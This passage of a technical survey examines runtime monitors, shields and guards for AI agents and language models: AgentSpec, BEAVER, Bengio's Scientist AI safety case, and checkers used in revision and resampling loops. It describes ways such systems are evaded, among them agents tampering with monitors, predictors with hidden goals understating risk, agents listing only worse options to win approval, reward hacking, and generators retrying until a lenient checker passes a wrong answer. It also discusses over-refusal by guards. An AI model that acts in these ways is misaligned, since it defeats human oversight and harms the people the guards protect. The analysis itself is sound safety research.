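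Some rules about time meet this condition. Suppose a manager's approval of a bank transfer expires after 24 hours. A monitor can't stop the approval from expiring, but it can block a late transfer. It can't enforce a rule that every approved transfer must happen within 24 hours, because that rule is broken when the time runs out, which the monitor can't prevent.

### Replacing a forbidden action

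A monitor can also substitute a permitted action for a forbidden one. In research on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, such a monitor is called a shield. Schneider argues that substitution at the moment of a violation doesn't let a monitor enforce any rule that it couldn't enforce by stopping the program. A monitor that could only substitute would enforce fewer rules, because sometimes no permitted action is left.

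In the hospital rota, for example, only C can work night three. Suppose the scheduler fills in one night at a time and starts with A, then C. It has not broken a rule yet, but nobody can now work night three, because nobody may work two nights in a row. A monitor that can only stop the scheduler will stop it there, leaving two nights without a nurse.

A shield needs information about what could follow each action, which is more than it needs to recognise a violation. On night two, it replaces C with B, and the scheduler can then complete the rota as A, B, C, A.

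### Rules for AI agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They designed a language in which users write rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, the conditions to check, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. AgentSpec's monitors can respond in four ways:

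- Stop the agent.
- Ask the user whether to go ahead.
- Carry out an action that the rule specifies in advance.
- Tell the language model that it has broken a rule and have it plan a different action.

A monitor that asks the user abstains, because it leaves the verdict to them. One that carries out a specified action is a simple shield. When the language model plans a new action, the agent generates it and the monitor still only checks.

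Wang and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk, and wrote a rule for each type. The agent refused many of the instructions but tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The rules flagged nothing for two types of risk, but in those cases the agent had not followed the instructions and its code did not contain the intended fault. Excluding those two types, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Of the 31 they let through, 22 were in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, such as through how long a calculation takes.

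When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false rejection. These rules only required a user to confirm the action, so each mistake took some of the user's attention, whereas a rule that stopped the agent would have blocked harmless work. The false rejection rate could be quite different in everyday programming, because the test contained only risky instructions.

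The second agent controlled a robotic arm and was given instructions such as to pour water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. It stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet.

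The third test used self-driving software in eight scenarios where it had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With the rules in place, it complied in all eight. The rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project, which makes the result less impressive.

These scenarios also show why agents need monitors that can do more than stop them. In two scenarios, the car got stuck behind an obstacle and never reached its destination, a liveness failure that stopping the car would not fix. AgentSpec's driving rules can change settings such as how closely the car follows others and how much room it leaves when overtaking.

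Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds on average, while the coding agent and the robot took 10 to 25 seconds per task. Waiting for a user or a language model to respond takes longer.

Writing the rules is harder than running them. Wang and colleagues had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the share of hazards caught and the precision (the share of flagged actions that were hazardous). But it also reports a recall of 71%, and recall is the share of hazards caught, so it isn't clear how many hazards got through.

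Some of o1's rules were too narrow, such as one to protect configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. A rule for the car made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the researchers' own rule had it slow down, keep its distance or overtake.

Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. AgentSpec's rule against spreading content from untrusted websites checks the program's source code for certain operations. Wang and colleagues think this is enough as a first safeguard, but acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Schneider also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor, which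 is hard to guarantee when an agent can write and run its own code.

### How often will a model break the rule?

A monitor deals with violations as they arise. *BEAVER* calculates in advance how likely a language model is to commit one in response to a given prompt. It requires a rule that is prefix-closed, which means that

if a text obeys the rule, so does every beginning of that text.

For finite texts, being prefix-closed is the same as being a safety property. A ban on "rm", a command that deletes files, is prefix-closed. "The reply is a date such as 2024-10-15" is not, because "2024" is not yet a complete date. BEAVER suggests replacing such a rule with one that requires the text so far to be the start of a valid date. The new rule is prefix-closed, but a monitor that enforced it by stopping the model could leave a user with "2024-10", just as it could leave a file open.

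A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all replies that obey the rule, but there are far too many. BEAVER instead builds a tree of beginnings that still obey it. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished beginning, runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds every continuation that obeys the rule. It drops each token that breaks the rule, along with everything that could have followed. At any point,

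lower bound = total probability of the finished replies in the tree,

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unfinished beginnings.

The true probability lies between the two, because the unfinished beginnings may or may not lead to replies that obey the rule.

The paper illustrates this with a toy model that has a 16-token vocabulary and has to write a command that lists files. The rule forbids deleting files, changing permissions and reading the user accounts file.

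| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the first step, BEAVER drops forbidden tokens with a total probability of 0.1, which lowers the upper bound on the probability that a reply follows the rule to 0.9. After ten steps, we know that a monitor enforcing the rule would have to stop between 20% and 30% of the model's replies.

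Sampling complete replies and adding up the probabilities of the different ones also gives bounds that are certain to hold. In the example, ten replies took 34 runs of the model but included only four different commands, and the bounds were 0.448 and 0.93. Sampling keeps producing the same likely replies, and it finishes each reply even after the reply has broken the rule.

The developers compared the methods on four open-weight models, with at most 100 runs of the model per prompt. In the mathematics test, a reply had to be a correct formula for a word problem. In the email test, it had to avoid revealing any of a set of personal addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails. In the programming test, it had to continue a piece of code without using a known insecure pattern, although the prompt encouraged insecure code. In the email and programming tests, the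 developers counted a prompt as risky if the upper bound was below 0.9, because that proves the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time.

| Model | Mathematics: average gap between bounds, sampling | Mathematics: average gap, BEAVER | Email: risky prompts out of 100, sampling | Email: risky prompts, BEAVER | Programming: risky prompts out of 204, sampling | Programming: risky prompts, BEAVER |
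|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.092 | 0.013 | 15 | 67 | 9 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.348 | 0.044 | 20 | 68 | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.157 | 0.022 | 16 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.122 | 0.019 | 18 | 69 | 0 | 50 |

BEAVER's bounds were six to eight times tighter in mathematics, and it found many more risky prompts in the other tests. These counts are minimums, since a prompt whose upper bound is still above 0.9 after 100 runs may be risky too.

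The comparison makes sampling look worse than it usually is, because here it had to produce bounds that are certain. If a statistical estimate is enough, a few hundred sampled replies would very probably reveal a model that breaks the rule 10% of the time. BEAVER needs fewer runs of the model, and an unlucky sample can't distort its result.

The guarantee is also narrow. It covers one prompt at a time, and the replies in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, or two to three lines of code. BEAVER needs the model's full list of probabilities for each token, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only through a service that returns text. The result also depends on how the application samples from the model. When the developers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.33, which makes a model favour its likeliest tokens, the number of risky programming prompts for Qwen3-4B rose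 from 68 to 110. (Beaver, the project's website, ranks models at a temperature of 1.)

In the programming test, the guarantee concerns only the patterns that the insecure-code detector matches, so a reply that passes could still be insecure.

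## Can a system that only predicts harm serve as a guard?

AgentSpec's rules cover only the dangers someone thought of in advance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants a guard that doesn't need such a list. Before an AI agent acts, a separate system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guard would block the action if this probability exceeded a threshold. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio calls the predictor a "Scientist AI" and presents LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop it.

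Suppose a hospital sets the guard's threshold at a 1% chance of harm. If its AI agent proposes to move a patient to another ward, and the predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.2%, the guard allows it. If the agent proposes a drug with a 3% chance of harm, the guard blocks it. The designers still have to specify what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

### Why separate prediction from action?

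Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They want a predictor that is highly intelligent but has no goals and can only report probabilities.

They trace unwanted goals to two common ways of training AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, and the system may find ways to earn the reward that nobody intended, such as taking control of whatever provides it. Staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them too. A system trained to imitate human text may also imitate people's deceptions and their drive for self-preservation.

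A system can predict harm without preferring any outcome. Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. In the 2025 paper, a classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it gains one if its training gives extra weight to one answer. Developers will usually consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, but they should act on that preference by lowering the threshold for an alarm, not by training the classifier to overestimate harm.

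A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warned that a skilled enough system might persuade its supervisors to give it more control, and suggested restricting it to a small set of safe answers. Predictions can also make themselves true. Suppose a bank's customers would withdraw their money if they read a forecast that it will probably fail, but would stay calm if they read that it will probably survive. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish.

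Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out each answer, much as a search turns a scorer into a generator. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous answers. They add that a guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or the system could find ways around it.

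### The most cautious plausible theory

How likely an action is to cause harm depends on how the world works, and several theories may fit the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that exactly one of these theories is right. If the guard averages the theories' estimates of the probability of harm, low estimates from the wrong theories can outweigh a high estimate from the right one. Using the highest estimate is safer, because it can't be lower than the right theory's estimate. But some theories are far-fetched, so the guard should consider only those that are reasonably plausible.

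Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After observing data D, the guard updates this probability by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ).

It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1, a theory counts as plausible if

its probability ≥ α × the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

The guard's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. Suppose there are three theories about the drug that the hospital's agent proposed:

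| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The drug suits this patient | 90% | 0.5% |
| It interacts with another medicine | 8% | 20% |
| The patient is allergic to it | 2% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 3%. With α = 0.1, only the first theory is plausible, because 8% is less than a tenth of 98%. The estimate is then 0.5%, and a guard with a 1% threshold allows the drug. With α = 0.05, the second theory is also plausible and the estimate is 20%. With α = 0.01, all three are plausible and the estimate is 50%.

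The guarantee depends on choosing a small enough α. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × the prior probability of the true theory,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

The proof relies on the fact that the true theory generates the data. Misleading evidence can lower this theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the probability stays at or above that level, it is greater than α. Since the total probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then counts as plausible. The guard uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories, so its estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

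This result makes several assumptions:

- The true theory is among those the guard considers, and its prior probability is above zero.
- The theories form a finite or countable set, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The guard can calculate the theories' probabilities and find the most cautious plausible one.
- Every theory gives a probability of harm for each action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. In this case, the guard multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and uses the theory with the largest product, which in the example is the second theory. After enough data, the estimate from this theory is never too low, but the result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

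Evidence about harm can be unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when patients are harmed and another predicts when the hospital's records report harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both will very probably count as plausible. If the designers treat tampering with the records as harm, the guard can then try to block the first attempt.

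### A machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has up to ten features, and a hidden rule determines which features raise its average payout. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules are few enough for the guard to consider every one. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the agent's search for reward conflicts with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns and ended early if the guard rejected every lever.

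With a very small α, the guard rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each rule had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies where the guard is most cautious and, in this test, earned little reward.

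The guard's estimates were too high more often than the theory guaranteed. With a large α, this was mostly because it overestimated the danger of fairly safe levers. For levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, its estimates were usually too low.

The researchers also tried a guard that knew the true rule. With a threshold of 10% per turn, the machine still exploded often, because 25 turns at a 10% risk each give about a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵). A guard that judges outputs one at a time can miss harm that arises from several together.

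This experiment tested a decision rule, not a Scientist AI, in a world with 1,024 possible theories. LawZero doesn't appear to have published any test of a working Scientist AI guard; its *Research* page presents theoretical work and experiments on existing language models. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues planned to build a first version by further training an existing frontier model, and later to train a predictor from scratch.

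### The 2026 safety case

The 2024 bound assumes the guard reports its estimate honestly. But a predictor with hidden goals could understate the risk of actions that serve those goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explain how they would do this and why they expect it to work.

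Bengio and colleagues start with the training data. Software would rewrite most text as a record that somebody made a claim, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. The predictor would also have to estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. A single fact can explain what many people say, so they expect the predictor to learn about the world and not merely to imitate people. A guard could then use the predictor to estimate whether an action will cause harm, rather than whether people would say it will.

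Training would push the predictor towards a single target, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data. Developers could not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. Suppose a hospital publishes forecasts of admissions and the developers keep whichever predictor proves most accurate. They might select one whose forecasts changed how many people came. Under the proposal, they could add the admissions figures to the data for a new predictor, but not use them to choose between existing ones.

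Even so, training never reaches its target exactly, and some imperfect predictors might be dangerous. The safety case defines a dangerous predictor as one that, even behind its guard, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Its main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All the predictors that could exist before training can be grouped by their distance from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so it rules out nothing.

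The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty lies in showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. For R, they consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guard for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guard would have to misjudge about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all of them would be

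0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a predictor that can't recognise gradual manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The argument therefore depends on how often a single weakness produces many mistakes, and the paper provides no evidence about this. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, and they suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

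A predictor might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The problem of getting that knowledge out is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says his system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The safety case claims only a partial solution. The predictor would have to explain its answers in explicit statements and assign each one a probability, so a false explanation should create inconsistencies that training penalises. But a process that never appears in these statements could still distort the estimates. The researchers rely on R and C being small to make this unlikely.

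### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for guarding frontier systems and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Its safety case is narrower, covering hidden goals that arise within the predictor but not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

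A guard's honest mistakes can do as much harm as deliberate deception. If the predictor has no information that a patient is allergic to a drug, it may estimate a low risk and let the agent give the drug. In the paper's terms, the predictor may match the probabilities that follow from its data, but the data may not contain enough information to recognise the danger.

The safety case also doesn't show that a larger system built around the predictor is safe. The researchers say such a system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. They would put any goals and decisions, including the choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts, in separate code that people can inspect. LawZero says it is now working on such agents, which will need their own safety case.

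### Assumptions that carry the difficulty

Critics can accept the mathematics of the 2024 bound and still doubt that anyone could meet its conditions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking whether the guard's theories include a true one is as hard as the original safety problem. This note has little authority, since the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written by language models. But the 2024 paper does state the assumption the note criticises, and the objection is serious.

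Even if the true theory is missing, the guard's beliefs still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth when observations are independent, so the note slightly overstates the problem in claiming that nothing useful remains. However, a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare danger, so this concentration doesn't restore the bound on harm.

The 2026 paper partly answers this objection by allowing theories to be computer programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that a true theory is among them, but it creates a problem for the 2024 bound because, in the 2026 paper, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. If each additional bit halves the prior, a 1,000-bit theory, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. A 95% guarantee would then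 require an α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

With such a small α, the guard would have to consider extremely improbable theories, and some of them would predict disaster from almost any action. More data would eliminate many of these theories, but not those that fit everything observed so far and differ only about what the next action will do. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem in the 2024 paper. They suggest that a trusted mentor could demonstrate safe actions, and that partial theories might avoid the need for one theory that describes everything correctly.

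Readers who doubt that C is small in the 2026 theorem can fall back on an argument that doesn't involve C. As a predictor approaches its target, the behaviour of its guard approaches that of a guard with ideal estimates. This argument applies only in the limit of unlimited training, and it assumes that the ideal guard would keep the total risk from all its decisions acceptably low.

### When refusing causes harm

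A guard that blocks every action above a fixed threshold treats refusal as safe. In the gambling experiment it was, because rejecting every lever simply ended the game. But suppose that the patient in the earlier example has a serious infection, and the hospital's options are:

| Option | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Give the drug now | 3% |
| Do nothing | 10% |
| Call a doctor, who decides within the hour | 2% |

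A guard with a 1% threshold blocks the drug. If nothing else happens, the patient's risk rises from 3% to 10%, even though the guard estimated the drug's risk correctly and followed its rule. Raising the threshold to 5% would solve the problem for this patient, but it would also allow a 3% risk for a healthy patient who doesn't need the drug.

The 2026 design avoids part of this problem by comparing the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. If p is the probability of harm after release and q the probability after withholding, the guard calculates

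ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)),

which is the change in the log-odds of harm. It withholds the output if the result reaches a threshold. Applied to the drug, with p = 3% and q = 10%, the result is −1.28, so releasing the output lowers the risk and the guard allows it.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it carries risk need separate analysis. A change in log-odds also doesn't measure how much an action raises the probability of harm. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by 2.31, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases them by only 0.41. A guard with a threshold of 1 on this increase would block the first action and allow the second, which adds about eleven times as much risk.

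Cautious estimates can also make options hard to compare. Suppose the true risks are 3% for the drug and 10% for doing nothing, and the guard's upper bounds are 40% and 30%. Both bounds are correct, but they make the drug look more dangerous than doing nothing. To choose between the options, the guard must compare their risks under each plausible theory, and which option is safer may depend on the theory.

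The result also depends on which alternative the guard compares the drug with. The drug is safer than doing nothing but riskier than calling a doctor, so blocking it would lower the risk from 3% to 2% if somebody then called one. The predictor can estimate the risk of all three options, but only if someone lists them. If it is given only the drug, its output can't show that calling a doctor would be better.

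The guard shouldn't rely on an untrusted agent to name the alternatives, because the agent could get a risky action approved by listing only worse ones. For agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend a cautious default action instead of simple refusal. The hospital could choose "call a doctor" as its default, have the guard compare each proposal with it, and make sure that blocking a proposal triggers the call. It would still need to check that a doctor is available, because the default's risk might be much higher than 2% at night.

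## What happens when outputs are revised, resampled or trained against a checker?

When a checker rejects an answer, the generator usually revises it using the checker's feedback or writes a new one from scratch. Developers may also use the checker's verdicts to train the generator. These steps change which answers reach the checker, so an error rate measured on a fixed set of answers may no longer hold. For this reason, Chen and colleagues first recorded their judges' grades without using them to decide anything.

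### Revising until the checker approves

Bayless and colleagues tested revision with ARc, their logic-based checker for company policies. They collected customer policies from six businesses and had a language model revise every answer that ARc did not find Valid. The share of Valid answers rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds.

Most of the gain came from answers that ARc had labeled Satisfiable, meaning that the policy allows them to be true but doesn't guarantee it. ARc gives a case where such an answer would be false, and the model can then add the missing condition. In the park example, the chatbot could change "$35.40 is not enough" to "$35.40 is not enough if you don't buy credits", which follows from the rules, though it would be more helpful to tell the visitor that three packs of credits are enough. Revision helped less when ARc could not translate an answer or its translations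 disagreed, because the problem was then in ARc's version of the policy, which might lack a variable, and changing the answer could not fix it.

These figures come from ARc's own verdicts, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were right. Bayless and colleagues also compared checkers on ConditionalQA-logic, the 522 answers from ARc's main test. Each checker gave feedback for up to ten rounds, and the same language model revised the answers. The table shows how many answers each checker approved. FACTS Grounding is a method for judging whether a document supports an answer.

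| Checker | Approved before revision | After one round | After ten rounds | Approved answers to 14 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three model judgments combined | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One model judgment | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 |

The last column is the clearest evidence of error. Human annotators had found that the source text did not answer those 14 questions, yet the two lenient checkers ended up approving an answer to every one.

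Stricter checkers also rejected many answers that a lenient one approved. Of the final answers that FACTS Grounding approved, the three combined judgments approved 54.2% and ARc only 9.6%, though ARc's figure means little because ARc rejects most correct answers too. The combined judgments had approved just 23.8% of the original answers, so feedback from a lenient checker did improve the answers by a stricter standard, but nearly half still failed it. By the paper's figures, the combined judgments also rejected about 43% of the revised answers that ARc approved, and FACTS Grounding rejected about 26%.

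### Checking each step as the model writes it

An early mistake can make the rest of a solution wrong, so it may help to check the work before the model finishes. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that tests equations while a language model is still writing. The program picks out each complete equation and calculates both sides, trying several values for any unknowns. If the two sides differ, it deletes whatever the model has written since, adds a short note giving the two values but not the correct equation, and lets the model continue. The program can interrupt an answer at most three times.

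Three open-weight models each answered 2,700 mathematics problems five times with the checker and five times without it.

| Model | Accuracy without checker | Accuracy with checker | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

The answers became only 6–7% longer, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

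Depending on the model, the checker found a violation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, and 21–51% of the flagged answers were right after correction. Multiplying the lowest rates, 22% and 21%, implies that the checker corrected at least 4.6% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, but the number of wrong answers fell by only 1.8%. Some answers that were right without the checker must therefore have been wrong with it. The checker may have interrupted sound work, or the model may have answered differently on another run.

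The checker also flagged many answers that would have been right anyway. It flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, but at most 27% of the model's answers were both wrong and flagged, so about half of the flagged answers were right without help. In some of these, the model had probably made a mistake and corrected it later. In others, the checker may have been wrong, because it tests each equation alone and some equations may hold only under the problem's assumptions.

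Testing equations one at a time can't reveal that the model misread the question, chose a bad strategy or calculated correctly from a false premise. The testing mostly helps a model solve problems more reliably when it can already solve them sometimes. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it solved in one, two or three of four attempts without the checker.

### Planners and outside critics

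Pairing a language model with an outside critic was central to a 2024 debate about planning. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't reliably make plans or check their own, but can suggest plans for sound critics to test. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati supported this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) with experiments on puzzles and planning problems. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a correct program checked them. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers only asked GPT-4 to try again after each rejection, so detailed feedback added little.

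GPT-4 is old, so its failures are weak evidence about how well current models plan. The case for outside checks has held up better, since GPT-5.4 also passed more planning tasks with VERAS than in an ordinary coding agent. But VERAS only partly supports the original argument, which relied on sound critics, because much of its success seemed to depend on a language model that looked for untested requirements.

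Elimelech and colleagues cite further studies in which models that reconsidered their reasoning without outside feedback failed to improve or got worse. They also cite evidence that a model can often correct a mistake once it knows where the mistake is, even if it would not have found it alone. Feedback therefore seems to help most when it locates the error.

### How many tries before a wrong answer passes?

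If most of the benefit comes from trying again, a developer could skip the feedback and keep generating new answers until one passes. This is called resampling, and it gives a checker many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, and a generator submits 50 wrong answers to one question. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes is

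1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

In practice, attempts at the same question are related, and the result depends on how. In every row of this table, a single wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing:

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one of 50 passes |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 64% |
| The checker accepts 20% of wrong answers to a tenth of the questions, and none elsewhere | 10% |
| The generator repeats the same wrong answer, and the checker gives it the same verdict | 2% |
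| There are 50 possible wrong answers, the checker accepts one, and the generator tries each once | 100% |

Repetition therefore protects against false acceptances. A generator that avoids rejected answers is more likely to get a wrong answer accepted, because it keeps trying new ones until one passes. Feedback can have the same effect because it identifies what to change.

Repeated errors also make resampling less useful, because a generator tends to fail on the same questions each time. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would not help much, because it struggles with mostly the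 same problems.

### A limit that more attempts can't raise

Even with unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are right. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

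s = tp + f(1 − p).

If the system submits the first accepted answer and makes at most N attempts, the chance that it submits a right answer is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts anything, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s doesn't depend on N. The table uses a checker that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Right answer after 10 attempts | After 50 | With no limit | Wrong answer with no limit |
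|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 60.6% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 26.2% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The same checker becomes less reliable as the generator gets worse. If a question is so hard that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, two out of three of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had language models write programs for HumanEval, used the benchmark's original unit tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger set. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched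 GPT-4o with any amount of resampling.

This is compatible with the finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, which Iyengar confirmed for programs on three benchmarks, because the two results measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's errors are three times as likely to pass, but the weak model makes so many more errors that 17% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% for the strong model.

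A proof checker like Lean has no such limit if the formal statement is right, because it never accepts an invalid proof. False rejections also matter less in resampling, because they only lead to more attempts unless the checker rejects every right answer the generator can write.

### Why later attempts are riskier

In the tests by Stroebl and colleagues, a program accepted on a late attempt was more likely to be wrong than one accepted early. This was because the tasks left for late attempts were hard, not because the generator got worse. Easy tasks mostly ended after an attempt or two, and a larger share of accepted programs are wrong on hard tasks.

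Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the tasks, 58% are easy, and the generator solves these with probability 0.87 per attempt. It solves the hard ones with probability 0.13. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give:

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted programs that are right |
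|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 38% |

(The third and fourth columns are shares of the tasks still open at that attempt.)

If an accepted wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to do harm than good. This is true even if attempts use no resources. If the harm is twice the good, one attempt is best.

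The researchers found similar results with real programs. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was greater, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all. When the harm was smaller, the best number varied a good deal between models, and the researchers could not explain why. The models they tested are also old, and a checker that wrongly accepts fewer programs would justify more attempts.

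Another option is to check each answer many times and take a majority vote. This removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but it can make errors that most checks share more common. For example, suppose a judge accepts each right answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of wrong answers are convincing, and that the judge accepts each of these 80% of the time and never accepts the other wrong answers. A single check then accepts 90% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. With a majority vote over very many checks, these figures approach 100% and 30%. If half of the answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 78.9% to 76.9%.

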